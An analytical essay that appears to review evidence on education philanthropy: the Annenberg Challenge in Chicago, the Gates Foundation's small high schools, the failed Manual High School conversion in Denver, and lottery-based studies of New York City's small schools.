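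The Annenberg Foundation errs in the other direction in its retrospective, claiming that the project's elementary students in Chicago went from half a grade behind the city average to a quarter of a grade ahead of their peers. In 1999, however, the Annenberg schools were still a percentage point behind the city in both subjects, and the final evaluation found no advantage in their gains. The first schools to get grants had been slightly poorer and lower-scoring than the city, and ten more networks joined in 1997, so some of the apparent progress may have come from adding new schools.

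### The Breakthrough Schools

In December 1999, as it prepared to cut most grants, the board picked 18 "Breakthrough Schools" to serve as models for the rest. Each was to get $50,000 a year for two years. The money went directly to the schools, which had more freedom in how they spent it than before.

The Breakthrough Schools did better than the other Annenberg schools in the project's last two years. They maintained or strengthened their leadership, cooperation among teachers and trust among adults, while the others did not. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors and advocacy groups, quotes the evaluators' conclusion that the project had given "too few resources and too little support to too many schools". It also notes that the Breakthrough Schools saw only modest effects.

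The Breakthrough Schools are weak evidence that the project should have concentrated its money, though people often cite them for this. The board chose schools that it already considered among its most successful, and these might have kept improving without the extra help. The other Annenberg schools were also a poor comparison because their average grant fell from $47,000 to $2,600 in two years, and a programme that ends abruptly can leave a school worse organised than before.

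The Breakthrough grants were not very concentrated either. At $50,000, they were only about 6 percent larger than the average Annenberg school's grant in 1999, though the 1999 average included the partner's costs. The results suggest that steady money, paid directly to a willing school, can help preserve good working habits. They don't show what a much larger grant would have done, and the evaluators reported effects on how adults worked, not on test scores.

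### Two reforms in the same schools

The founders had assumed that the existing school administration and the 1988 system of local control would last. In June 1995, five months after Chicago won the grant, the state gave Mayor Daley control of the schools. He appointed Paul Vallas, his former budget director, as chief executive.

Vallas put schools on probation and sent managers to oversee them if fewer than 15 percent of their students reached national norms on the Iowa tests. If a school still did not improve, he could replace its staff. Students in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a set score to move up. Those who missed it went to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. The administration later added citywide standards and lesson plans.

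Some of this helped the Annenberg schools. New and repaired buildings made teaching easier, and the threat of probation persuaded teachers in some schools that they needed to change. But the project encouraged teachers to set demanding intellectual work and examine what students produced, while Vallas judged schools by a standardised test. In some schools, principals and teachers set the partner's work aside to focus on test preparation, which they saw as the quickest way to comply. Vallas could take control of a school from its principal, while a partner could offer it at most $47,000 in an average year.

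In its critique, the Fordham Institute had said the problem was a lack of pressure on city schools. Chicago's schools under Vallas had both pressure and outside advice, but the pressure sometimes kept them from using the advice.

Vallas's policies also applied to the comparison schools. If the policies raised scores equally in both groups, the evaluation still gives a fair estimate of what the Annenberg grants added, though two complications remain.

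The district's policies may have reduced the effect of the grants. A partner's plan for better writing lessons might have worked in a school where teachers had time for it, but not in one preparing for the Iowa tests. If so, the estimate is accurate for Chicago under Vallas but too low as a forecast for a district without such policies.

Many comparison schools also had partners. The administration assigned outside organisations to schools on probation, and schools could hire their own. If, for example, one comparison school in three had an equally useful partner, the estimate would miss a third of the partners' effect, which is unlikely to hide a large effect.

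*Study looks at 20 years of Chicago school reforms* (Zubrzycki, 2011) reports on a later Consortium study of two decades of data. The study found that elementary reading had improved little, despite a widespread belief that reform had brought significant progress. It also found that the racial achievement gap had widened, though high schools had made some progress. The citywide rise in scores therefore does not show that Vallas had the better method. The Annenberg schools had kept pace with a city where elementary students' reading had probably improved only slightly.

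### Local design did not prevent failure

Chicago's results are some evidence against the view that education philanthropy fails mainly because distant donors impose their plans. The people who designed this project knew the city's schools well and had fought for years to give them more independence. They let each network choose its own method. In response to what they saw, the project's staff moved the emphasis from time, size and isolation towards teaching and teacher training, and dropped several weak networks.

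Chicagoans themselves made some of the most damaging decisions. They chose to fund over 200 schools, route the money through inexperienced partners and leave the goals open. They also went ahead with the plan after a new state law changed who ran the schools. The board approved its first grants about five months after the law passed, and those early decisions used up much of the money that would otherwise have been available later, Shipps and colleagues found. When Shipps and colleagues interviewed the city's leaders in 1997, about half of those in business and government would not guess at the project's goals or strategy.

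Chicago's plan was also local only in a narrow sense. Professors, advocates and foundation staff designed it, and teachers entered it mostly through networks that partners led. A plan written by teachers might have turned out differently. But Chicago's plan was far from top-down, since neither the donor nor his national advisers chose the methods. Its schools still raised their scores no faster than similar schools without a grant.

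## The Gates Foundation's small high schools

The Gates Foundation started its high school programme in 2000, as the Annenberg board in Chicago was winding down most of its grants. The two donors admired similar schools. The Gates Foundation paid to copy models such as the Met in Providence, Rhode Island, and High Tech High in San Diego, which had much in common with the schools in Sizer's coalition. *Contrasting Paths to Small-School Reform* (Shear, Means and colleagues, 2008), an evaluation of the programme, reports that the foundation had invested over $1.5 billion by 2006.

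Robelen (2005) reported in *Gates High Schools Get Mixed Review in Study* that the foundation had supported more than 850 new schools and nearly 700 existing ones. By then it had committed about $1 billion, or roughly $650,000 per school. That is about four times what the average Annenberg school in Chicago received over six years, though outside organisations spent part of the money in both programmes.

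### From small size to better teaching

Tom Vander Ark, the foundation's education director, believed that even the students most likely to fail could do very well in much smaller schools, where teachers worked in teams and knew them personally. The foundation later summarized its aims as "rigor, relevance and relationships". Rigor meant a demanding course of study for every student, often without separate classes for stronger and weaker students. Relevance meant projects and internships connected to students' lives. Relationships meant that every student had an adult at school who knew them well.

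The foundation suggested no more than 100 students per grade, or about 400 in a four-year high school. Its theory of change was that small schools would build closer relationships, which would lead to better teaching and higher achievement. In a school this size, a few teachers can share the same hundred students and compare notes on each one. They notice sooner when a student stops coming, and students who trust their teachers may accept harder work from them.

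Small size does not itself make lessons more demanding, and it creates some problems for teachers. Public funding depends on the number of students, so a small school can afford few administrators, and teachers take on office work. A teacher may also have to teach several subjects.

A start-up school usually opened with only a ninth grade (students of about 14) and added a grade each year. Its founders picked the teachers, and most of its students had chosen to come. A conversion school was an existing large high school that its staff divided into three to five units of about 400 students each, usually in the same building. Conversions seemed likely to reach far more students. In *Failed Breakup of H.S. in Denver Offering Lessons* (Gewertz, 2006), Harold Brown, whose organisation oversaw small schools on 15 campuses in Ohio, said that nobody could create enough start-ups to reach millions.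 The foundation paid for both kinds through intermediary organisations, each of which took on four to 60 schools.

### The research behind the idea

Advocates thought researchers had already established that small schools were better. An article from ASCD, an association of educators, cited Kathleen Cotton's 1996 review of 103 studies. Many of those studies found that students did better in small schools, and none found that they did worse. The article concluded that it seemed "morally questionable not to act". Of the 23 studies of achievement that Cotton cited, the American Federation of Teachers, a union, counted nine that favoured small schools and 14 that found no effect.

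Much of this research also failed to account for differences between the students at small and large schools, according to *Assessing the Effects of Small School Size on Mathematics Achievement* (2008). Barbara Schneider of Michigan State University tried to correct for this by controlling for students' family backgrounds, courses and activities. Education Week's *Smaller Not Necessarily Better, School-Size Study Concludes* (2006) reports that small schools helped only the students already most likely to attend them, who were mostly white and suburban or rural. Urban and minority students in the largest schools, whom the foundation most wanted to help, would have gained no significant advantage from smaller ones. By the time Schneider presented these results, the foundation had committed more than a billion dollars.

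The evidence for conversions was even weaker. *Small Schools*, a research review that favours smaller schools in poor communities, warns against applying its conclusions to schools within schools, on which there was little research.

Vander Ark also relied on his own school visits. He told Robelen that he had visited 100 great schools, noticed that they were all small and autonomous, and assumed that this was a path to improvement. He would have had to visit 100 bad schools as well to test the idea.

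### Why small schools crowd the top of the rankings

A list of the best schools will include too many small ones even if size has no effect on learning. Wainer (2007), a statistician, explains why in *The Most Dangerous Equation*. A few unusually strong or weak students can move the average of a small school a long way, but they hardly affect a large one. Abraham de Moivre worked out the size of this effect in 1730:

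SD of school averages = SD of student scores ÷ √(number of students tested)

Suppose that individual scores have an SD of 100 points and that chance alone decides which students go to which school.

| Students tested | Calculation | SD of school averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 ÷ 10 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 100 ÷ 40 | 2.5 points |

In a state with 500 schools of each size, all equally good, about 11 of the small schools would still average more than 20 points above the state mean, because about 2.3 percent of a bell curve lies more than two SDs above the middle. A large school would have to be eight SDs above the mean to match them, which practically never happens. The state's ten highest-scoring schools would therefore all be small. About 11 other small schools would average more than 20 points below the mean, but people looking for good ideas don't visit low-scoring schools.

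Wainer and Harris Zwerling found this pattern in fifth-grade scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3 percent, four times that group's share of all the schools. But nine of the 50 worst were also in that group. Across all the schools, average scores hardly changed with size.

In the eleventh grade, larger schools had higher averages. Wainer suggests this is because they can offer more courses and more specialised teachers. He cites Mountlake Terrace, a high school in suburban Seattle that used a Gates grant to split its 1,800 students among five schools. Students complained that their new school had only one English teacher and one mathematics teacher. But the Pennsylvania scores are weak evidence for this explanation, because larger high schools may also have had richer students.

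Wainer accuses the foundation of spending over a billion dollars on a theory that rested on ignorance of de Moivre's formula. His criticism applies to Vander Ark's tour of great schools, but it is too harsh on the programme as a whole, because the foundation also had some favourable research and a plausible account of how small size would help. The formula implies only that a list of top schools is poor evidence that small schools are better. A particular kind of small school could still be better than the large school it replaced, and finding out requires a comparison group.

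### Results in the start-up schools

In 2001 the foundation hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR) and SRI International, two research organisations, to evaluate the programme. Over five years they collected data from more than 100 schools with 22 sponsors. They surveyed students and staff, visited schools and obtained test scores from districts. They also asked experienced teachers from other schools to score tenth-grade assignments and the students' work on them.

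Students and teachers at 24 start-ups, surveyed in the schools' first year, reported more personal attention, higher expectations and more respect than those at 15 large schools that were planning to convert. Attendance was significantly higher than at ordinary high schools in three of four districts. "There's no place to hide here," said a parent whose child had started attending more regularly. In both districts with promotion figures, more ninth-graders moved up to the tenth grade.

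The evaluators compared classwork from 12 start-up schools, then in their third or fourth year, with classwork from eight nearby large schools with similar students.

| Share rated moderate or better | Start-ups | Large schools |
|---|---|---|
| English assignments: rigour | About half | About half |
| English assignments: relevance | 30% | 15% |
| Mathematics assignments: relevance | 20% | 4% |
| Students' English work: quality | 44% | 29% |
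| Students' mathematics work: quality | Under 20% | Under 20% |

The theory of change was right about relationships and relevance but mostly wrong about rigour. Teachers in the start-up schools set English work that was more relevant than the work set in large schools, but no more demanding. Their mathematics assignments were somewhat more rigorous, but few assignments in either group of schools reached a moderate level of rigour.

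Students may have produced better English work because they tried harder for teachers they knew, or because more motivated families signed up for the new schools. The evaluators adjusted for earlier achievement and background, but these adjustments cannot fully account for motivation.

Mathematics was a problem throughout the programme. Vander Ark pointed out that a small school might have two mathematics teachers working on their own with students who were years behind. Teachers of other subjects could help with reading and writing, but few could help with algebra. Staff also struggled to fit mathematics into projects and to find qualified teachers who had taught it through projects.

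The evaluators compared test scores from 25 start-ups in four districts with scores from ordinary high schools in the same districts, adjusting for students' earlier scores and backgrounds. In one district, start-up students did significantly better in both English and mathematics. In the other three, the differences were not significant. With an average of about six start-ups per district, the evaluators could easily have missed a modest gain.

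Students at the foundation's small schools had entered high school well behind. Robelen reports that in some districts the start-ups' reading scores were below average before the evaluators adjusted for this, and above average afterwards. Some critics made the scores sound worse. A 2008 commentary on Rediff, for example, stated that the small schools had lower test scores than other high schools in the same districts.

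The comparison also leaves out any harm to neighbouring schools. A critic in Education Week (2006) complained that the programme had disrupted whole school systems with hundreds of thousands of students. If a start-up school attracts a district's keenest teachers, other schools lose them, and the gap between the two groups overstates the benefit to the district.

### Why the conversions stalled

For the conversions, the evaluators looked mainly at how schools changed. They surveyed seven large high schools before they split and 26 of the resulting small units in their second year. They also graded classwork from 12 large schools and, two years later, from 30 of the units that replaced them.

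Students and teachers reported more personal attention, higher expectations and more respect, but students became less engaged in their schoolwork. Assignments were more relevant but no more rigorous. Students' English work improved, but their mathematics work got worse. Attendance and promotion rates did not improve. In three districts, the evaluators found no significant difference in test scores between the converted schools and ordinary high schools.

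In the first two or three years, dividing the school into units left staff little time to improve lessons. The building had one gym, and all the science laboratories were in one wing. Teachers asked to join particular units, which sometimes made the units unbalanced. At a school the evaluators call Logan, most teachers of the International Baccalaureate, a demanding diploma course, ended up in the same unit, along with many of the strongest students. At another school, most of the coaches and athletes ended up together. Some units had no qualified teacher for a subject, so their students had to take it in another unit, which weakened the separation between units.

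Each unit was supposed to have a theme, such as technology or the arts, but most offered only a few courses on it. Students lost honours classes, electives and sometimes sports. Unlike students at start-ups, who had known they were joining an unfinished school, students at conversions saw their own school taken apart. The decline in mathematics has a more specific explanation: the schools had more turnover among mathematics teachers than English teachers, and they relied more on beginners and long-term substitutes.

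District offices often kept treating the units of a converted school as one school. Some required one leader to represent all the units, handled hiring and budgets for the whole building, or kept student records on systems that could not separate them by unit. One converted school became a large school again when its district stopped supporting the change. Intermediary organisations were also less likely to supply a complete design and curriculum to conversions than to start-ups, although conversions had more to undo.

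The start-ups' advantage over the conversions probably came partly from who joined them. Start-ups attracted volunteers, while conversions kept their existing teachers and students, often in failing schools. A funder who wants to change high schools across the country has to reach people who did not volunteer, so the conversions were a more realistic test of that goal.

Shear and colleagues thought their results could mean either that the converted schools needed more time or that reorganising them was too weak a remedy. They cite earlier studies that found gains two, three and five years after large schools reorganised.

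### Manual High School

Manual High School in Denver was one of the first conversions the foundation paid for. Denver ended desegregation busing in 1996, after a court order ended, and the new attendance boundaries concentrated poor students at Manual. By 2000 it had the lowest test scores in the state, according to Chalkbeat (2014). PBS's *Smaller Scale Schools in Denver* reports that the principal, Nancy Sutton, had the idea of splitting the school. She had been spending too much time on operations to lead her teachers properly. About a third of the veteran teachers left because of the plan.

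The Denver school board approved the conversion in April 2001. That August, some 1,200 students returned to three schools, one on each floor. In *What Went Wrong at Manual High?*, Lichtenstein (2006), who had been research director at the intermediary organisation, blames the foundation for the rush. Its grant ran for three years and could not be renewed, and this deadline affected every part of the work. But local officials were impatient too. Elaine Berman, then president of the school board, told Gewertz that the money was available and "we didn't want to waste another year planning".

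The foundation required each of the three schools to be autonomous, and the outside partners refused to negotiate this. The gym was on the first floor and the media centre on the second, and students from other floors could not use them. Staff split class sets of textbooks three ways, although classes were no smaller than before. The schools could not share electives either. Meanwhile, the district was preparing a new curriculum for all its schools, and many district staff saw the schools' special themes as an obstacle.

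Evaluators found that attendance and relationships with teachers improved at Manual, but more than half the students in its area went to school elsewhere. The schools lost state funding for every student who left, so they cut staff and courses, which gave other students a reason to leave. Only 20 percent of the ninth-graders who started in 2001 graduated four years later. From 2003 to 2005, no student reached the advanced level on the state's mathematics and language tests.

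District officials proposed to phase out Manual High School gradually, but in February 2006 the board voted to change that plan, as Chalkbeat's *Missteps, red tape and lax oversight plagued Manual High School's turnaround* (2014) recounts. Manual closed that June. Three months later the foundation gave the district $300,000 to plan a new Manual, according to its grant record, *Denver Public Schools* (2006).

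Vander Ark decided that Manual was one of about a thousand American schools that were "just too hard to fix," and that districts should replace them. He contrasted Manual with three small schools in San Diego, where the district had been committed to the idea and had chosen talented leaders. Lichtenstein objected that the foundation was shifting the blame. Everyone his staff interviewed, from district officials to teachers, had wanted the conversion to improve the school.

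Both accounts are incomplete. A local principal proposed the split and a local board rushed to approve it, so Manual was not simply a top-down project. But the foundation set the deadline and the rule on autonomy, which made the local mistakes harder to correct.

Before Manual closed, the intermediary had published a list of lessons, including the need for at least a year of planning, five years of support and proven school designs. Lichtenstein pointed out that researchers had known nearly all of these before the conversion began.

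### A change of strategy and an early end to the evaluation

In October 2005 the foundation announced that it would move away from conversions and give grants to selected districts with a record of improvement. Explaining the change to Robelen, Vander Ark said he had created programmes with "some weak assumptions" and that "giving a failing school autonomy is a bad idea". He also thought the foundation had paid too much attention to individual schools and too little to the districts around them.

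New grants paid for districts to plan better teaching, with $2.3 million for Chicago and $1.4 million for Atlanta. Vander Ark reasoned that a $2 million plan could help a city spend a billion-dollar budget better. Weiss had found the same hope behind the neighbourhood programmes of the early 1990s.

Marshak (2010) argues in *Why Did the Gates Small-High-Schools Program Fail?* that Vander Ark should have known better from the start. Deborah Meier and other founders of successful small schools had told him that a small school needed its own leadership, a clear mission and teachers who believed in it. Conversions seldom had all of these. Marshak estimates that the foundation wasted more than a billion dollars on them, but that looks too high, since more than half the schools the foundation had supported by 2005 were new.

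He is also too confident about the start-up networks. He notes the Big Picture schools' 92 percent on-time graduation rate, for example, but families had chosen those schools, and he does not estimate how the same students would have done elsewhere.

The foundation also ended the AIR and SRI evaluation after five of its planned eight years. In *Foundation Shifts Tack on Studies*, Viadero (2006) reports that most of the schools had been carrying out reforms for only three or four years. Michael Kirst, a professor of education at Stanford, objected that such reforms take five to ten years to show their full effect. Vander Ark replied that the schools in the study no longer represented the foundation's grants, and that a database covering every school it supported would give better information. Paul Hill, who had advised on the original evaluation, thought the researchers could have changed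 the sample instead. Becky Smerdon, one of the lead evaluators, supported the decision because the foundation had already absorbed the main finding, that it needed to focus on teaching.

Kirst had the better argument about the start-ups. The foundation wanted to get more students through high school and ready for college, but a school that opens with a ninth grade has no graduates until the end of its fourth year. The test scores were from 2003–04 or earlier, when the oldest start-ups in the study were in about their third year. The evaluators could describe how small schools began, but they had little evidence on whether students finished better prepared. A database of the foundation's own schools could not replace the comparison group either.

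### Gates's verdict

In January 2009, Gates wrote that many of the small schools had higher attendance and graduation rates than their peers, but that most had fallen short on the foundation's measure, the share of students who graduated ready for college. He thought the weakest results came from schools that had avoided radical steps, such as letting the principal choose the teachers or change the curriculum. He also acknowledged that the foundation had done better at creating schools than at changing existing ones.

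By this standard, a higher graduation rate was not enough. But a student who graduates unprepared for college may still be better off than one who drops out. Later evidence also made these gains harder to dismiss. Besides the lottery studies in New York, Education Week (2016) cites Northwestern University research that found higher graduation rates at Chicago's small schools, even though they generally served more disadvantaged students.

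Gates planned to keep funding copies of the schools that had done best. Almost all of them were charter schools with much longer days, and he had visited several. Longer days may well have helped, but Gates, like Vander Ark on his tour of 100 great schools, was inferring what works from what successful schools had in common.

For the rest of the strategy, Gates relied on research showing that student achievement varies twice as much among classrooms in the same school as between schools. Some of that variation exists because schools group stronger students together, so teachers do not account for all of it. But Gates concluded that a great teacher mattered more than a great school, and the foundation turned to studying what made some teachers more effective than others.

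## New York City's small schools and the lottery evidence

The first students in what became the strongest study of small high schools were still seniors in New York City when Gates published his verdict in January 2009. They had started ninth grade in autumn 2005, weeks before the foundation announced its change of strategy. Their results, and those of later classes, changed the understanding of what the foundation's money had done.

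### Closing large schools and opening small ones

Mayor Michael Bloomberg gained control of the city's schools in 2002 and appointed Joel Klein as chancellor. By 2008 Klein's department had closed 31 large high schools, where graduation rates averaged only 40 percent, and had opened more than 200 small ones, many of them in the same buildings. More than 100 of the new schools admitted students regardless of their grades, and each took in about 100 to 120 students a year. The lottery studies focus on these non-selective schools.

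The Gates Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Open Society Institute started the programme with $31 million. According to the Gates Foundation's internal documents, it spent about $135 million on small schools in the city between 2000 and 2007, though more than a third of that went to purposes other than starting and running schools. Anyone who wanted to open a school, whether a teacher, a parent group or a non-profit, had to submit a proposal to the city and compete for approval.

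### How chance decided who got in

Each year a computer assigns about 90,000 entering ninth-graders to the city's high schools. Students list up to 12 schools in order of preference. The non-selective small schools gave priority to students from their own borough and those who had made themselves known by visiting or meeting staff at a school fair. When a school had room for only some of the students in a priority group, the random order in which the computer processed them determined who got in.

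*Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?* (Bloom and Unterman, 2014) gives the example of a school with 120 places. After the computer has placed everyone it can in schools they liked better, 360 students remain.

| Priority group | Students | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Same borough, known to the school | 80 | 80 |
| Same borough, not known | 160 | 40 |
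| Other borough, known | 50 | 0 |
| Other borough, not known | 70 | 0 |

Only the 160 students in the second row were in a lottery, which admitted 40 at random and turned away the other 120. The system created a small experiment like this at every oversubscribed school each year, although nobody designed it to.

Winning a place is not the same as taking it. Some winners went elsewhere, and some losers got into a different small school. Researchers correct for this with a division:

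Effect of attending = gap in results between winners and losers ÷ gap in their attendance at small schools

In *Small High Schools and Student Achievement*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak (2013) found that lottery winners had spent 0.46 more years in small schools than losers by the time they took the state mathematics exam, and scored 0.06 SD higher. Dividing 0.06 by 0.46 gives about 0.13 SD for each year in a small school (0.14 using unrounded figures). This method assumes that winning the lottery affects a student's results only through the school attended. It estimates the effect on students whose school depended on the lottery, which may differ from the effect on students who would have attended a small school anyway.

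### Graduation, exams and cost

Bloom and Unterman worked at MDRC, a non-profit research firm, and the Gates Foundation paid for their study. They followed 12,130 students who entered lotteries for 84 schools and started ninth grade in 2005, 2006 or 2007. About 90 percent were black or Hispanic, and about two-thirds read below grade level when they arrived.

| Outcome | Small schools | Comparison students | Difference (points) |
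|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated in four years | 70.4% | 60.9% | 9.5 |
| Graduated in five years (first two classes) | 73.6% | 64.7% | 8.9 |
| Ready for college English | 40.2% | 33.4% | 6.8 |
| Ready for college mathematics | 24.6% | 24.7% | 0.0 |

"Ready" here means scoring at least 75 on the state's Regents exam, the score that exempted students from remedial classes at the City University of New York. The graduation gain equals about half the gap between white students and students of colour in the city. For Black boys, the gain was 13.5 percentage points. Most of the extra graduates earned the standard diploma, which required a score of at least 65 on each of five Regents exams.

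About a fifth of the students disappeared from the city's records before the fourth year, but lottery winners and losers did so at nearly the same rate. If none of the missing students graduated, the effect would still be 8.5 points. New York's teachers also marked their own students' exams, and suspiciously many scores fell at or just above 65, but Bloom and Unterman found that this excess was no bigger in the small schools than elsewhere.

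New York's small schools cost the city no more to run than larger schools, even though fewer students share the cost of a principal and an office. The cost per graduate can be calculated from the study's figures for its first two classes.

| | Small schools | Comparison students |
|---|---|---|
| Five years' spending per entering ninth-grader | $57,195 | $59,774 |
| Graduated within five years | 73.6% | 64.7% |
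| Spending per graduate | about $77,700 | about $92,400 |

The small schools spent about 16 percent less per graduate. Half of the saving per student came from the fifth year of high school, which fewer of their students needed. Their teachers were also younger and earned less, but using the city's average salary for every teacher changes the result little.

These figures leave out private money. Outside partners gave each school cash and services worth about $625 per student per year, and the Gates Foundation aimed to give each new school roughly $100,000 a year for five years. If a school admits 110 students a year and the start-up money is spread over ten years of entrants, these two sources add about $3,000 per student and bring the cost per graduate to about $81,700, still well below the comparison figure. Other foundations and the city also gave start-up money, but nobody has a full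 account of it.

### A second team and the same lotteries

Abdulkadiroğlu and his colleagues, economists at Duke and MIT, analysed the lotteries separately, using a different statistical method and including only students who had ranked a small school first. Their sample covered 108 of the 151 non-selective programmes. The two studies drew on many of the same students, so the second is more a check on the first team's methods than an independent replication.

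It found almost the same effect on graduation, a little over 9 points. College enrolment rose by 7 points, mostly at the city's public four-year colleges. Scores rose on all five of the main Regents exams, by 0.09 to 0.18 SD for each year in a small school, but scores on the SAT, the national college admissions test, did not rise. City auditors had flagged 12 of the schools for odd patterns in exam marks or course credits. Without those schools, the graduation effect was slightly larger, but the gain in English fell to 0.05 SD and was no longer statistically significant.

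The teams seem to disagree about mathematics. Bloom and Unterman counted students who reached 75, while Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues averaged all the scores, so both could be right if the gains came among students who stayed below 75. The second team also found no drop in the share of students needing remedial mathematics, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Shih, Unterman and Nash report in *Improving High School Math Outcomes*, a January 2026 MDRC brief, that small schools helped most with mathematics when students were already good at it on arrival, which is hard to reconcile with gains only among lower-scoring students.

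The city's annual school surveys help explain the graduation results. Students at the small schools were far more likely to say that the adults they saw every day knew who they were. They also missed about four fewer days of school a year than lottery losers, who missed 27. But they had fewer courses and activities to choose from, and more of their teachers left each year. Relationships improved, as the foundation's theory of change had predicted, and in New York better results followed.

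### College degrees and jobs

MDRC kept following the students, and in 2019 Rebecca Unterman and Zeest Haider reported on their progress in college. Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools* (2019) noted that the schools had no clear effect on finishing a degree. This was an early result, since many students take more than four years to finish.

The newest study, MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026), extends the results by two years. It covers 16,000 students from four entering classes, six years after they were due to leave high school. Going to a small school raised immediate college enrolment by 9.5 points and the share with a four-year degree by 2.5 points, but had no effect on employment or earnings. FutureEd's *Small Schools' Long-Term Effects on Student Outcomes* reports that 53 percent of small-school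 students went straight to college, compared with 43 percent of the comparison group, and almost 15 percent earned a bachelor's degree, compared with 12 percent. About 10 percent of each group earned a two-year degree.

The small schools raised college enrolment by 9.5 points and bachelor's degree completion by 2.5 points, or about 26 extra degrees for every 100 extra enrolments. The rate was similarly low among comparison students, who earned about 28 degrees for every 100 who enrolled. If the extra degrees went to the extra students, those students finished college about as often as the comparison students who enrolled, and the low completion rate has more to do with the colleges, or with preparation that neither kind of high school provided.

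The lack of an effect on earnings is harder to explain. MDRC points out that many of the students were still studying, and 24-year-olds with new degrees have had little time to earn more. But most of the students who earned a high school diploma did not go on to get a degree, and six years should have been long enough for a diploma to help them find work.

### Chicago: more graduates, no higher scores

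Chicago opened 22 small high schools between 2002 and 2006, also with Gates money, but they held no lotteries that researchers could use. Barrow, Schanzenbach and Claessens (2015), in *The impact of Chicago's small high school initiative*, used distance instead. A student who lived a mile closer to a small school was about 5 percentage points more likely to attend one. If families did not choose their homes to be near a small school, students who lived closer should otherwise be similar to those who lived farther away, and the division used for the lotteries works here too.

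The correction mattered because Chicago's small schools attracted weaker students, who had scored about 0.2 standard deviations below their eighth-grade classmates. They still graduated at about the same rate as those classmates. In the fullest version of the analysis, attending a small school raised on-time graduation by 20 percentage points, from a base of 48 percent.

The 20-point estimate for Chicago comes from the fullest comparison, between students who share both a postal code and a neighbourhood school, and its margin of error runs from about 8 to 32 points. Comparing students who share only one of these gives estimates of 7 or 9 points, neither of which is statistically significant. Chicago's small schools probably did help students graduate, but the size of the effect is far less certain than in New York.

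Test scores did not improve. Mathematics scores may have fallen slightly on the ACT, a college admissions test that all Illinois students took in eleventh grade. This is partly because a school that keeps weak students from dropping out has more weak students taking the test. Barrow and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating scores for students who did not take it, and still found little sign of a gain.

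Graduation requirements also differed between the two cities. Illinois students had to take the state test to get a diploma, while New York's standard diploma required them to pass five exams. A Chicago school could therefore raise its graduation rate by persuading students to keep attending and earn their credits. This had some value for teenagers who would otherwise have dropped out, but it meant the schools would look like a failure if judged only by test scores and a success if judged only by graduation rates.

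### What New York had that other cities lacked

Small size cannot be the whole explanation. The small high schools New York opened after 2002 raised graduation rates, but Bloom and Unterman cite a study, also based on distance, which suggests that those the city opened in the 1990s, when Annenberg money was supporting such schools, lowered them.

The new schools were start-ups. Klein told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that other cities had failed because they divided large schools without building new cultures. Chicago allows a rough test of his claim because it had both start-ups and conversions, which were large schools divided into smaller ones. By the distance method, start-ups raised on-time graduation by 18 points and conversions by 7, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove that the two types differed. Chicago later closed or merged all but one of its conversions.

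New York's founders also had to win approval. By 2008 the city was judging proposals on ten criteria, such as a demanding curriculum and a structure that would let teachers and students know each other well. Founders had to explain how they would teach, evaluate teachers and spend their budget. According to *Headed to College* (Unterman 2015), a team from the unions, the foundations, the school system and a non-profit oversaw the competition in the early years. Unterman calls the process "bottom up", which is only partly right, because the Gates Foundation had settled on small schools and on "rigor, relevance and relationships" before anyone wrote a proposal. But the foundation did not choose the schools alone, and founders picked their own themes, from theatre to maritime studies.

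The school system wanted the schools to succeed. An office reporting directly to the chancellor supervised them, whereas officials in Denver had treated Manual's special themes as an obstacle. Experienced intermediary organisations such as New Visions for Public Schools helped founders hire staff and plan. The teachers' union resisted the closures, but it helped plan the new schools and sat on their hiring committees. Its members kept their contract. A new school that displaced teachers from an old one had to draw half its staff from the displaced teachers who met its requirements.

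No study has isolated which of these conditions mattered. The main intermediaries used different teaching models but had broadly similar results, which suggests that the details of a model mattered less than what all the schools shared. A city with fewer experienced organisations, or with a hostile school board, might see much smaller gains from the same plan.

### Would it work for other students?

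Only oversubscribed schools held lotteries, so Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues describe their results as evidence about "possibilities" rather than about the effect of all the small schools. Still, their sample included over 70 percent of the programmes. The city had closed 13 of the 151 schools by the time they wrote, which suggests that not every proposal it approved was good.

Unusual keenness among applicants also doesn't seem to explain the results, because the keenest students did not gain the most. The gain in graduation rates was 8 points for students who had made themselves known to a school and 12 points for those who hadn't. It was 8.5 points for students who had ranked the school first and 15 points for those who had ranked it third or lower.

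The evidence has a bigger gap for students with disabilities and those still learning English. The city at first let new schools limit how many of these students they enrolled. Chalkbeat's *Report again finds graduation rate gains at city's small schools* recounts how critics cited this policy to challenge MDRC's early reports. Bloom and Unterman later estimated gains of 13.8 points for students in special education and 4.9 for English learners, but the groups were small and neither result was statistically significant. The lotteries did not include students who needed separate special education classes.

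As a result, lottery winners also had stronger classmates. The average student at their schools had entered with math scores 0.07 standard deviations below the city mean, compared with 0.28 below at the schools the losers attended. Some of the benefit may have come from those classmates, and a city cannot give every student stronger classmates.

### Were other students worse off?

According to Barshay's column in FutureEd, large schools grew more crowded as old schools closed and the new small schools filled one grade at a time. If crowding harmed the comparison students, who were not admitted to the small schools, the lottery results overstate the benefit of attending one. Graduation among comparison students still rose from 58.3 percent in the first class to 65.1 percent in the third, though crowding may have slowed the rise.

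Kemple (2015) studied 29 of the closures in *High School Closures in New York City*. In Education Next's *School Closures In New York City*, he reports no systematic effect, good or bad, on students who were already enrolled. Younger students who would probably have gone to a closed school ended up at somewhat better ones, and their chances of earning a standard diploma improved substantially. But the city's Independent Budget Office examined six closing schools and found that enrolled students became less likely to earn a more rigorous diploma, according to City & State's *Phase-out process at some high schools hurt students, new IBO report finds* (2016). Kemple's larger sample deserves more weight on the typical closure, but some closures may still have done harm.

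Kemple's result for younger students also means that the lotteries may understate what the whole reform achieved. The lotteries compare the small schools with the city's other public high schools of all sizes, but not with the 31 failing schools that the city had closed.

### Leaving before the results came in

The foundation made its last major pledge to New York's small schools in 2005. The city opened 49 non-selective ones in 2004, the peak year, and only four in 2008. MDRC published its first lottery report, *Transforming the High School Experience* (Bloom, Thompson and Unterman), in June 2010. By then the foundation had been moving away from small schools for more than four years and had committed to a new strategy based on teachers.

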